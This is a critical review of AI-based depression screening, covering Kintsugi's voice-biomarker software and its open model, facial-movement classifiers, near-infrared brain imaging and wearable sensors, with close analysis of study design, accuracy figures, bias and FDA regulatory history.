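Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, describe version 1 of the product. A person answers the question "How was your day?" and has to produce at least 25 seconds of speech. The software then goes through these steps:

1. It converts the recording to a standard format, which reduces differences between microphones.
2. It measures the energy in 40 frequency bands from moment to moment and computes 20 further numbers that summarise the shape of the sound spectrum, roughly the timbre.
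3. It adds the output of two existing networks. One is data2vec, from Meta, which turns speech into lists of 1,024 numbers that have no simple meaning. The other is Pyannote, designed to tell speakers apart, which produces 512 numbers describing the voice as a whole.
4. It compresses all of this to 1,024 numbers and feeds them to a four-layer neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1.
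5. A score above 0.5631 gives the answer "Signs of Depression Detected", and a score below 0.4449 gives "Signs of Depression Not Detected". Anything in between gives "Further Evaluation Recommended", which leaves the matter to the clinician.

Mazur and colleagues trained the network on recordings labelled by the speaker's PHQ-9 score. The software doesn't identify emotions as an intermediate step, so it is a condition-only system. A clinician who receives a flag cannot tell whether it came from long pauses, a flat pitch or something else. Hart (2026) notes in a report for The Verge, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, that Kintsugi never publicly detailed which features drive its predictions.

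For the model that Kintsugi released, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz took Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition network, and trained it further on about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people. DAM therefore learns its own features from the audio, whereas version 1 relied on a fixed set of measurements. It gives separate scores for depression severity and anxiety, and users can convert the depression score into three levels or set their own thresholds. Some of the training labels came from clinician-administered questionnaires. Abramenko and colleagues call the model "clinical-grade", but their documentation contains no accuracy figures.

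They also describe DAM as working without linguistic content, but this is hard to guarantee. Whisper was originally trained to transcribe speech, so its internal features have to carry information about words, and further training could preserve that information wherever it helped predict the questionnaire score. Researchers would have to test whether the words matter, for example by having everyone read the same text.

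### The 2025 study

Between February 2021 and July 2022, Mazur and colleagues recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, and paid them $5 each. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 failed at least one eligibility criterion and another 6,574 sent invalid audio files. The remaining 14,898 had completed the PHQ-9 and recorded an answer about their day.

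Paid online surveys attract duplicate and fraudulent entries, and staff checked for both, so the loss of five in six participants is not very alarming. The rule about 25 seconds of speech is more worrying because depressed people tend to say less, so it may have removed some of the people a clinic would want to find. Mazur and colleagues don't break down the reasons for exclusion, so the size of this effect is unknown.

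The researchers trained the network on 10,442 people and kept 4,456 for validation. The software returned "Further Evaluation Recommended" for 920 people in the validation group, about 20%, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. The headline results therefore come from 3,536 people, about a quarter of the 14,898 mentioned in the abstract.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
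|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a definite answer | 71.3% | 73.5% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% |

It is reasonable for a tool to leave uncertain cases undecided, but a clinic would still have to deal with that fifth of people. If high PHQ-9 scores were as common among them as among the rest, the software correctly flagged about 57% of everyone with a high score and correctly cleared about 58% of everyone else.

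In some ways the study is much better than most work on the interview corpora. Each person contributed one recording, to either the training set or the validation set, so the network could not succeed by recognising speakers it had heard in training. People with high and low scores recorded themselves in the same way, at home, which rules out the crudest shortcuts based on recording conditions. The sample is large enough to give narrow confidence intervals (69.0% to 73.5% for sensitivity).

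Mazur and colleagues report that they set the two thresholds to minimise false positives and false negatives, but not whose recordings they used. They describe only two sets of people, which were used, according to a caption in the paper, to "train and tune the model and evaluate its performance". If they tuned the thresholds on the validation set, the figures are somewhat too high. With thousands of people and only two thresholds, the effect would probably be small. It would be larger if they had also used the validation set to choose between networks or features, which they do not discuss. Either way, the study has no external validation, because both sets came from the same recruitment drive.

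Three of the five authors, Alexa Mazur, Harrison Costantino and Prentice Tom, worked for Kintsugi, held equity in it and helped develop the device. The other two, from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, declared no conflicts. The US National Science Foundation paid for the research, but Kintsugi fully controlled the data and the decision to submit the article.

Mazur and colleagues compare their results with those of other screening questionnaires, whose sensitivity and specificity they put at between 60% and 90%. This comparison is too generous to the voice test, because researchers usually score questionnaires against a clinical diagnosis, while Mazur and colleagues scored the voice test against a questionnaire, the PHQ-9. They put the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity at 88%, so some of the people counted as correctly flagged were not depressed. The software also missed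 more than borderline cases, since the people it missed had an average PHQ-9 score of 14.2, well above the cut-off of 10.

Among people with high depression scores, the software missed 41% of the men and 26% of the women. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it may have learned too little about men, who made up only 27% of the training set. They also mention research in which models wrongly associated a masculine voice with a lower chance of depression. The second explanation fits the numbers better. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 143% for both sexes, which suggests that the software separates high from low scorers about equally well among men and among women but rates men lower overall. Features designed to tell speakers apart would make it easy to pick up a speaker's sex. If so, a lower threshold for men would detect more of the depressed men but also raise more false alarms.

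### Flags in an ordinary population

Just over 45% of the participants had high PHQ-9 scores, perhaps because depressed people are more willing to join a study about depression. Mazur and colleagues compare this with a rate of 8.6% for major depressive episodes in the United States and acknowledge that their positive predictive value of 69.3% depends on the higher rate. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at each rate and assumes that all of them get a definite answer.

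| Of 1,000 people with a definite answer | At the study's rate | At 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 325 | 61 |
| Wrongly flagged | 144 | 242 |
| Missed | 131 | 25 |
| Correctly cleared | 400 | 672 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 20% |

When 8.6% of the people tested are depressed, about one in five positive results is correct. A negative result is correct 96% of the time, but a doctor learns little from it because 91% of the people tested are not depressed.

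The calculation combines figures for two different outcomes. The 8.6% refers to major depressive episodes, while the software's sensitivity and specificity refer to PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more. With the PHQ-9's 88% sensitivity and specificity, about 185 of the 1,000 people would have a high score, and only 76 of those would be depressed. If the voice software detects depression only to the extent that it detects high scores, about 38% of the people it flags would have a high score and about 16%, or one in six, would be depressed. Most of the PHQ-9's own positives would also be wrong, with only about 41% correct.

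### The case for screening more people

The developers' best argument is that false alarms are a weaker objection if the alternative is no screening at all. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that doctors screen for depression in under 4% of primary care encounters, even though a US expert panel has recommended screening all adults where follow-up care is available. Software that analyses speech would need no form and almost no staff time. Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that even if the software gave no answer for 35% of patients, it would screen about 15 times as many people as doctors do now (transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025).

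The 4% is a share of encounters, not patients. Someone who sees a doctor four times a year and fills in one questionnaire is screened at a quarter of their visits, so the share of patients whom doctors screen in a year must be higher than 4%, though it could still be low. Chang's factor of 15 treats an answer from the software as equivalent to a completed PHQ-9.

Mazur and colleagues do not propose to treat people on the strength of a flag, so a fairer test is to suppose that everyone whom the software flags or cannot decide about then fills in the PHQ-9. In a group of 1,000 patients, 86 of them depressed:

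- Giving the PHQ-9 to a random 4% would find about three of the 86.
- Using the voice software first would send about 480 people to the questionnaire and find about 58.
- Giving everyone the PHQ-9 would find about 76.

On these assumptions, the voice test is much better than current practice. Compared with giving all 1,000 patients the questionnaire, however, it saves about half the forms but misses 18 depressed patients. A practice that can manage 480 forms could probably manage 1,000, since patients can fill them in on a phone before the appointment. The voice test would therefore have to prove useful in practices where that doesn't happen, perhaps because a busy doctor is more likely to act on a prompt about a particular patient than on a general policy. This is plausible, but no doctors used the software in the 2025 study, and Mazur and colleagues call for research on its effect in clinical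 use.

### Four years with the FDA

Kintsugi planned to apply through the FDA's De Novo pathway, a route for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no equivalent on the market. Before applying, companies can meet the agency to discuss what evidence it will want. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the slides for Chang's appearance before the committee, lists four such one-hour meetings, one a year from 2022 to 2025. They covered the choice of reference standard, the design of the main trial, the minimum accuracy and, last, clinical usefulness.

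The company also registered three studies that used a clinician's structured interview as the reference standard, which is far better than the PHQ-9. Kintsugi completed the first, with 132 people in California. The software analysed audio from the diagnostic interview, in which people describe their symptoms, so a good result would not have shown that the software works on small talk. For a second pilot with up to 500 people, Kintsugi planned to collect separate recordings and aimed for equal numbers of depressed and healthy people.

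The third was the pivotal study, meant to support the application. Kintsugi planned to compare the software with a SCID-5 interview in up to 1,000 adults who reported some disruption to their daily activities. It excluded people who had a voice disorder or a history of stroke, or who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, though primary care clinics see all of these patients. Recruitment began in March 2025, and Kintsugi expected to finish that October, but in early 2026 the registry still listed the study as enrolling. None of the three registry entries contains results, and the company does not appear to have published any from the pivotal study.

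Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever filed the application. Its slides from November 2025 refer to a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests the company had filed. But while presenting those slides, Chang called the study "upcoming" and described it as "being submitted". Hart, who interviewed her after the closure, reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. Neither Hart nor *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang's letter announcing the closure, mentions a refusal. Most likely, Kintsugi never filed the complete application, in which case the FDA never ruled on whether the software works.

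Chang blames the FDA process. She told the committee that cycles of a hundred days or more are very hard on a startup. She told Hart that much of the time went on teaching the regulator about AI, and that federal government shutdowns added to the delay. In her letter, she puts total spending at $30 million. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed startups, attributes to her a figure of more than $16 million for the FDA process alone, with another $1 million to $4 million needed to finish. Her complaint about cost is credible, but it does not explain the missing results, because any company selling a diagnostic aid has to run a trial against a proper diagnosis at some point, with or without a regulator.

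Releasing the model does not solve this problem. Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis in health at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the records of training and testing that regulators expect, so another company could not simply submit DAM to the FDA. Hart also suggests that employers or insurers might use the model on people without clinical safeguards. Chang thinks underuse is the more realistic risk, arguing that the organisations most tempted to abuse the model face the highest barriers to deploying it.

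### Was the required accuracy out of reach?

Chang also told the committee that the standard, the SCID-5, was unreliable. She said clinicians using it agree with a kappa of only 0.28, so even a perfect model would reach only 75% sensitivity and specificity. In its slides, Kintsugi describes 75% as a lower bound with a 95% confidence interval. If that was the agreed minimum, the measured result had to be higher. In a trial with 500 depressed participants, for instance, measured sensitivity would have to be about 79% for the whole interval to lie above 75%.

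Her arithmetic is roughly right. Suppose that half of a group is depressed and that two clinicians each make the correct diagnosis with probability *s*, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = s² + (1 − s)²

Chance agreement is 0.5, so the formula for kappa simplifies to

κ = (2s − 1)²

A kappa of 0.28 gives *s* = 0.76. Software that was always correct would then match a clinician's diagnosis only 76% of the time, and it would probably fail a test that required the whole confidence interval to be above 75%.

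The argument uses the wrong kappa. The figure of 0.28 matches the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians did not use the SCID-5. Chang seems to have applied a result from ordinary interviews to the SCID-5, which is a structured interview. If the kappa were 0.6, then by the same formula perfect software would match 89% of diagnoses, well above 75%. The slides also list an "adjudication process" for the pivotal study among the topics discussed with the FDA. Adjudication usually means that further experts review the diagnoses, which should have made the standard even more reliable.

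Unreliable diagnoses cannot explain the results of version 1. Mazur and colleagues tested it against the same questionnaire it was trained on, completed by the same kind of volunteers, and it still scored below 75% on both measures. Leaving more people undecided could raise these figures, and Chang's example allowed for 35% undecided, compared with 20% in the 2025 study. But leaving more people undecided would also weaken the claim that the software can screen everybody.

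### The open model in pregnant women

Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, provide an outside test of DAM. They first ran it, unchanged, on DAIC-WOZ and on 219 people from E-DAIC, and it reached AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.708. That is respectable for a model that uses only audio and had not been trained on the corpus. By comparison, the audio component trained on ANDROIDS was close to chance on E-DAIC when Ishikawa and Duke tested it. DAM's two results are not independent, though, because E-DAIC consists of the DAIC-WOZ participants plus 86 others, so at least 133 of the 219 people were in both tests.

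The researchers then studied women who were about 22 weeks pregnant, recruited through an online survey panel. The women made several recordings and filled in two questionnaires, the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which many maternity services use. DAM could process recordings from 149 of the 390 participants, because the others' recordings did not meet its minimum duration. After further exclusions, 136 participants remained.

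DAM's AUROC in these women was 0.510 when the PHQ-8 defined depression, no better than guessing, and 0.645 when the Edinburgh scale did. The model, the women and the recordings were the same in both tests.

Wiley and colleagues' explanation is that the PHQ-8 asks about sleep, appetite and energy, which pregnancy disturbs even in women who are not depressed, while the Edinburgh scale concentrates on feelings. DAM's scores did rise with answers about crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.26. Of the 17 questions the researchers checked, only the one about crying remained significantly correlated with the scores after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

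The contrast between the questionnaires is also less certain than it looks. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.019 to 0.248. They had also removed the self-harm question from the Edinburgh scale and given all the other questions the same answer options, so it was a somewhat different instrument. They ask for a replication, and until there is one, the finding is best treated as promising but unconfirmed.

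Even the weaker conclusion is a problem for anyone selling such a test. DAM failed against the PHQ-8, which is nearly identical to the questionnaire used to label its training data, and nobody could have predicted this from its performance on the interview corpora. Wiley and colleagues add that DAM's scores are distributed similarly whether or not it works, so a maternity clinic using it would see nothing wrong in the scores if it failed.

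The study also provides evidence on whether DAM's results depend on the words people say. Against the Edinburgh scale, its AUROC was 0.653 when women talked about their pregnancy, 0.597 when they talked about something else, and 0.544 when they read a set passage aloud. Wiley and colleagues point out that this order follows the tasks' similarity to DAM's training recordings, which were of spontaneous speech. Alternatively, DAM's results may depend partly on what people say. Everyone said the same words only in the reading task, where the confidence interval, from 0.434 to 0.651, includes chance. The intervals for the three tasks overlap and nobody has compared the tasks formally, so both explanations remain possible. Running DAM on actors' readings of transcripts from depressed and non-depressed people would be an inexpensive way to test whether the words matter.

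Wiley and colleagues also built their own model from the pregnant women's recordings and information about each woman's neighbourhood. It scored 0.494 on the outcome they had registered in advance. They tried 16 combinations of speaking task and definition of depression, and none beat chance after they corrected for the number of attempts. A team that reported only its best combination could easily have claimed a modest success. Depression may still be detectable in the voice during pregnancy, since DAM did pick up some signal from the same women.

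### Voice markers more widely

Researchers have good reason to look for depression in the voice. In *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026) reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression. Depressed people generally spoke more slowly and quietly, paused more, and had a lower or less varied pitch, though the findings varied. These are differences between groups, and most of the studies were small, with a median of 104 participants. The largest had 14,898, the same number as Kintsugi's study.

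Only two of the 68 studies tested their findings on independent data. How researchers collect speech also matters. In one study described by Uy and colleagues, a picture-description task predicted loneliness, but free storytelling by the same participants did not. Wiley and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 depression studies in which accuracy varied with the diagnostic criteria, consistent with their own result from the two questionnaires.

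Kintsugi intended its software to run in the background while patients talked to their clinicians. In 54 of the 68 studies, participants performed a set vocal task, such as reading aloud or describing a picture. Three studies recorded people passively in daily life, and one analysed conversations between clinicians and patients. Uy and colleagues found no study that had evaluated background voice monitoring in routine care.

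## Facial movement and body signals as signs of depression

Voice tests require speech, and people with depression often say little. Cameras and wearable sensors can collect data from someone who is silent or asleep. Like Kintsugi's software, most systems that researchers have built with these devices are condition-only. They distinguish depressed people from others by movement, heartbeat or blood flow, without identifying an emotion.

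### Action units and depression

In the Facial Action Coding System, action unit 12 pulls the lip corners up, as in a smile, and unit 15 pulls them down. Unit 17 raises the chin, and unit 4 lowers the brows. Programs such as OpenFace estimate how strongly each unit is active in every frame of a video, along with gaze direction and head angle.

Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, list the patterns that earlier studies linked to depression. Depressed people tend to use unit 12 less and units 15 and 17 for longer, and they move their eyes and heads less. Studies agree less on the details. Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, describe one study in which depressed people smiled often but briefly, and another in which they smiled less and showed more contempt. In a third, from 2009, unit 14,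 which tightens the corners of the mouth, was enough on its own to identify depression with 88% accuracy.

### From a German trial to American interviews

Sadeghi and colleagues tested whether such patterns carry over from one country and setting to another. Their German recordings come from a trial of a smartphone training for depression, with 128 people diagnosed with a depressive disorder in SCID-5 interviews and 128 matched healthy controls. The American recordings are the E-DAIC interviews, labelled by PHQ-8 score.

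The German participants sat in front of a phone that filmed their faces. In a preparatory phase, they only watched as videos they had recorded themselves alternated with words such as "hopeless" and "happy". They then read gloomy thoughts about themselves aloud while melancholic music played. The training that followed had four groups of equal size. One answered statements with set verbal responses, one changed facial expressions on instruction, one combined both, and a control group matched geometric shapes.

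OpenFace produced 49 measurements per frame, and the researchers summarised each with 18 statistics, such as the average and range. That gave 882 numbers per person, which they usually cut to between 5 and 20 before training a classifier. They then tested the classifiers, unchanged, on the other country's recordings. The table gives the AUROCs. Labels for the German participants came from the SCID-5.

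| Training data | Test data | Preparatory phase, all groups | Range over seven choices of phase and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Germans | Americans | 0.70 | 0.55–0.70 |
| 80% of Germans | Americans | 0.57 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Americans | Germans | 0.57 | 0.57–1.00 |
| 80% of Germans | Other Germans | 0.66 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Americans | Other Americans | 0.58 | – |

The best model trained on Germans scored higher on the American test set (0.70) than a model trained on other Americans (0.58). This is encouraging, given that the language, task and labels all changed. But the test set has only 17 depressed people and 39 others, so the 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.54 to 0.86. The 0.70 is also the highest of 28 German-to-American results, which average 0.61 and differ in the phase and group, the number of people used for training and the definition of depression. All 28 are above 0.5,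 which suggests a real but weak signal, though all were tested on the same 56 people, so they aren't independent confirmations.

In the other direction, one American model reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but its macro-F1 was only 0.33, the score a model gets by giving everyone in an evenly split group the same answer. Most of these test groups had 13 people or fewer. In a group of six depressed people and seven others, moving one depressed person from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.17. Sadeghi and colleagues warn against relying on these figures. The one larger German test group, with about 50 people, gave an AUROC of 0.57.

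The depression labels may have added to the noise. Ishikawa and Duke counted 86 people in E-DAIC as depressed, but Sadeghi and colleagues count 66, and their table of participants lists 20 people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more as "not depressed". If the researchers used those labels, they trained their models on some wrong answers and may have tested them against others. In Germany, 31 of the 128 healthy controls scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 they filled in at home, but only one did so on the PHQ-9. The choice of questionnaire would therefore have changed which people a model was trained to classify as depressed.

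### Does the situation matter most?

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that how well a model transfers from one situation to another depends above all on how similar the two are. People who deliberately change their expressions may hide the slowness and flatness that come with depression. Their habitual behaviour remains visible when they only watch, and it resembles how people look while listening in an interview. A model trained on reactions to a demanding emotional task relies on signs that seldom occur in conversation.

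This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. As the trial is described, the four groups did the same thing in the preparatory phase because their training had not yet begun, so any differences between them in that phase should be due to chance. Yet the agreement between actual PHQ-8 scores and those predicted from this phase (1 is perfect, 0 is none) was 0.31, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.00 in the four groups. These differences are about as large as the differences between phases that the theory is supposed to explain. The best prediction of American severity scores, at 0.21, also came from an active task rather than passive watching.

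Eye movements may be more promising, since gaze measures contributed most to the best models in both directions. Sun, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked eye movements as candidate digital biomarkers of depression severity*, tracked the eyes of 155 people aged 14 to 20 while they looked at emotional faces and then tried to look at a remembered location. Participants with more severe depression took longer to look at all three faces, switched between them less often, and were slower to find the remembered location, but they did not look reliably longer at negative faces. Depression affected how they looked around more than which emotion drew their attention, which favours condition-only systems over emotion-first ones.

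Sun and colleagues' exploratory classifier, which was not intended as a diagnostic test, sorted people into four levels of depression severity with 67% accuracy. The participants without depression came from the community and the patients from a clinic, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect treatment or other aspects of being a patient.

### Hand-designed measures, deep learning and fairness

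Bilalpur and colleagues compared two ways of analyzing faces. In the classical approach, researchers choose what to measure, which in this study was 293 statistics on action units, head movement and blinking. In the deep approach, a network pretrained on nine million face images produces its own features. They tested both approaches on 148 mothers, 73 of them with depression, discussing a family problem with their child, and on 135 interviews between 50 patients and their clinicians.

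The patient interviews are a more useful test than most datasets. All the patients had a diagnosis of depression at the start of treatment, and the software had to tell whether they still had marked symptoms at each interview, a task a doctor might well want help with.

| | Mothers, classical | Mothers, deep | Patients, classical | Patients, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
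| Balanced accuracy after training on the other setting | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fairness by race | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Fairness by sex | – | – | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so neither approach is close to clinical use, and neither kept its accuracy when the setting changed. This fits Sadeghi and colleagues' view that the situation matters, but the two settings also differ in how the researchers defined depression, where the camera stood and who took part. The 2009 study, which used interviews from the same Pittsburgh database, reported accuracy close to 80% for automatic measures of the face. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they show no obvious improvement after 17 years of better software.

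To measure fairness, Bilalpur and colleagues calculated the share of depressed people and the share of non-depressed people flagged in each group. For each share, they divided the lower group's figure by the higher group's, then reported the smaller ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the groups were flagged at equal rates. The deep model's 0.54 means that, among either depressed or non-depressed people, one racial group was flagged almost twice as often as the other. Among patients, a classical model that used only action units was much fairer by this measure, with ratios of 0.87 for race and 0.98 for sex.

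Only seven of the patients were non-white, however, and they account for 16 interviews, so one or two people could change these ratios substantially. The measure also doesn't show whether a tool is useful, because one that flagged people at random would score as almost perfectly fair.

### What body sensors record

| Measure | What the device records | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Time between successive heartbeats, from chest electrodes or a light sensor on the wrist | The nerves that speed up and slow down the heart |
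| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin | Sweat glands, which the body's "fight or flight" nerves control |
| EEG | Voltages at the scalp, hundreds of times a second | Large groups of brain cells firing together |
| Near-infrared imaging | How much light returns after passing through the forehead | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, which changes a few seconds after brain activity |

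Sweat and heart rate are fairly direct measures of arousal, because the nerves that prepare the body for action control both. Fear, anger, delight and climbing stairs can all activate those nerves, so a jump in skin conductance indicates arousal but not what the person felt. Researchers can check a measure of arousal by making a task harder or having people exercise, but they have no comparable check for a named emotion.

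EEG and near-infrared signals are not easy to interpret, even though they come from the brain itself. *Digital mental health*, a 2022 journal editorial, describes a headset with a single EEG sensor whose results for depression agreed with other tests in 61%, 63% and 91% of cases in three samples. The other tests ranged from the PHQ-9 to one in which people draw a house, a tree and a person. Without knowing how many people were depressed and how many were healthy, readers can infer little about sensitivity or specificity from these agreement rates.

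### Near-infrared imaging: 90% of 60 people

Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal feature-based investigation of major depressive disorder and emotion recognition*, report 90% accuracy in recognizing depression and 85% in recognizing emotion. They placed light sources and detectors on the foreheads of 30 patients and 30 healthy controls and took readings at 22 positions. The participants listened to happy, calm and frightening sounds and to white noise, for 18 seconds at a time with 20-second breaks.

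The patients had higher blood oxygenation than the controls during the happy and calm sounds and lower oxygenation during the frightening ones. The researchers suggest that depression alters how the front of the brain handles negative emotion. When they compared the groups at each position, they found differences at only two, both during the frightening sounds. With 22 positions and three kinds of sound, there are 66 comparisons, and about three should fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. The stronger difference, at p = 0.002, is better evidence, but it would not remain significant after a strict correction for 66 comparisons.

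If the classifier was right about 54 of the 60 people, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 80% to 95%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in who took part. It assumes that each person's recordings were kept in either the training or the test data, which is easy to get wrong when everyone hears 16 sounds. It also assumes that the test participants' data weren't used to design the model. Chao and colleagues select the most discriminating positions before they train the classifier, and if they used all 60 people's data for that selection, the reported accuracy is too high.

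The 85% for emotion measures how well the model identified the type of sound someone was hearing, such as a happy or a frightening clip. Other listeners had rated the clips beforehand, but a participant may have been bored by a clip that was meant to frighten. The categories did not include sadness, the emotion most obviously related to depression.

The comparison between groups is also not specific to depression. The patients scored about three times as high as the controls on questionnaires for anxiety (11.5 against 4.0) and insomnia (15.6 against 5.7). A model that detected anxiety or insomnia could have separated the groups. Chao and colleagues name only one instrument for the psychiatrists' evaluation, the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is a short test of memory and orientation and cannot diagnose depression.

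In a larger and more carefully designed study, *Machine learning classification of fNIRS signals in patients with major depressive disorder*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded fNIRS signals from 98 patients and 51 controls at rest and while they produced as many phrases as possible from given Chinese characters. At least two experienced psychiatrists had assessed each patient. The researchers used nested cross-validation, repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the participants, tuning the model only on the rest, and then testing it on those set aside.

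Shan and colleagues' best model classified 84% of people correctly, while labeling everyone depressed would have been correct for 66%. The model flagged 92% of the patients but also 31% of the controls, and the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from 54% to 81%. If the same rates held in a population where 8.6% are depressed, the rate used earlier for Kintsugi's test, about 22% of the people flagged would be depressed. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same people on whom they report the results and excluded patients with other mental disorders. They also had no external validation, which they say must come before routine use.

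Accuracy was lower still among students, who are closer to a screening population. *Machine Learning Based Identification of Depressive Symptoms Among Students* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.67 and 66% accuracy for near-infrared imaging at a Chinese university. The comparison is rough because the equipment and tasks differed, but students with symptoms are probably harder to tell from their classmates than hospital patients are from healthy volunteers.

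### Pooled results for wearables

*The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) is the broadest recent review. It covers 132 studies with 57,852 participants, and 22 of the studies could be pooled. The pooled averages describe differences between groups, not the accuracy of a tool.

| Measure | Studies | Difference in depressed people | 95% interval |
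|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fall asleep | 5 | 4.8 minutes longer | 2.5 to 7.0 longer |
| Time in bed | 3 | 32 minutes longer | 18 to 45 longer |
| Total sleep | 8 | 3 minutes shorter | 16 shorter to 11 longer |
| Physical activity | 5 | 0.71 standard deviations lower | 0.09 to 1.33 lower |
| Heart rate | 5 | 2.8 beats a minute higher | 2.6 lower to 8.2 higher |
| Variation between heartbeats | 4 | 4.8 milliseconds lower | 12.1 lower to 2.6 higher |

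Activity is one of the clearest markers, but a modest one. A difference of 0.71 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 if activity follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. Lee and colleagues also calculated that a new study would probably find activity in depressed people to be anywhere from 2.18 standard deviations lower to 0.71 higher than in controls, so in some settings depressed people might be more active. The heart measures, which many device makers advertise, show no reliable average difference.

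Lee and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. They judged most of the 59 studies of diagnostic accuracy to have a low risk of bias in how they ran their tests, but nearly half of the studies had participants who did not match the people a clinic would use the tool on. Of the 73 case-control studies, 70 did not compare participants with those who declined. Severely depressed people may be less willing to wear a device for weeks, which would leave an easier or at least a different group in the studies.

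A second meta-analysis looks far more favourable. In *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled results from wearables and found a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 93% and an AUROC of 0.96. On those figures, a wristband would detect depression more accurately than the PHQ-9.

These figures come from far fewer people than they appear to. By Liu and colleagues' count, 11 of their 16 studies used one public dataset, Depresjon, and nine studies list the same 55 people, 23 of whom had depression. Pooling these results as if they were independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Several teams also cut each recording into many samples. One obtained 4,125 samples from the 55 people, and another, which reported 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, obtained 3,574. If the teams put samples from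 the same person in both the training and test data, their models could have scored well by recognising that person's routine. In a study that counted each of the 55 people once, two of the models had sensitivities of 61% and 65% and specificities of 75% and 78%.

Every accuracy figure that Liu and colleagues pooled comes from internal validation. They rated 7 of the 16 studies at high risk of bias in model validation and another 3 as unclear. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of their 132 studies had external validation. A wider review of mental health devices, *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (2026), found that 23% of studies reported validation in independent groups and that 67% had fewer than 100 participants.

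### Medication, sleep, fitness and anxiety

Even a perfectly replicated difference between patients and controls might have little to do with depression, because many other things alter the same signals.

Medication can shift a body signal in the opposite direction to the illness. Some research suggests that before a depression begins, people reach dream sleep unusually early in the night. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which patients on an antidepressant reached it later than usual. A model trained mostly on treated patients could therefore learn the drug's effect and miss people who have not yet seen a doctor, whom screening is meant to find. Heart measures have a similar problem because beta-blockers slow the heart and several psychiatric drugs speed it up.

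Sleep is also hard to use as a sign of depression because some people with depression hardly sleep, while others sleep ten hours and still feel exhausted. Lee and colleagues think this may be why total sleep does not differ on average between people with and without depression. Poor sleep is also common among people who have young children, work night shifts or live with chronic pain.

Fit people have slower resting heart rates and more variation between beats. Since depressed people tend to exercise less, a model that uses heart data may partly be measuring fitness. It would then flag inactive people who aren't depressed and could miss depressed people who exercise regularly.

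Anxiety may be the hardest to separate because it so often accompanies depression. In the large Digital Mental Health Study, scores on the PHQ-8 and on an anxiety questionnaire correlated at 0.75. Sun and colleagues adjusted for anxiety, and most of their findings on eye movements held up. Such adjustment shows that a signal is related to depression beyond its link with anxiety, but researchers would need to test a device on both anxious and depressed patients to learn whether it can tell them apart.

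### Comparing people with themselves

Comparing a person with their own past reduces many of these problems, because their age, usual heart rate and long-standing prescriptions stay roughly the same from month to month. If a woman who normally walks to work and sleeps seven hours starts staying at home and lying awake, the change is informative even if her new levels of activity and sleep would be ordinary for someone else. Lee and colleagues recommend looking for such changes from a personal baseline instead of applying one threshold to everybody.

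They also cite evidence that the signals change as depression worsens or improves. In one study that followed patients over time, activity fell during depressive episodes and rose as symptoms improved. In another, early changes in how long people stayed at home predicted whether they would get better. The useful signal also seems to vary between people. In one model, total sleep was the best predictor for 21% of patients, although it hardly differs between groups on average. Shan and colleagues mention earlier studies in which near-infrared signals from the front of the brain grew stronger as patients recovered.

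Treatment can also make this kind of evidence hard to interpret. *Smart Devices and Wearable Technologies to Detect and Monitor Mental Health Conditions* (2021) describes a study in which EEG readings from a wearable device changed after patients received ketamine. The change might reflect recovery or a direct effect of ketamine on the brain. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare patients who improved after taking ketamine with patients who took it but did not improve.

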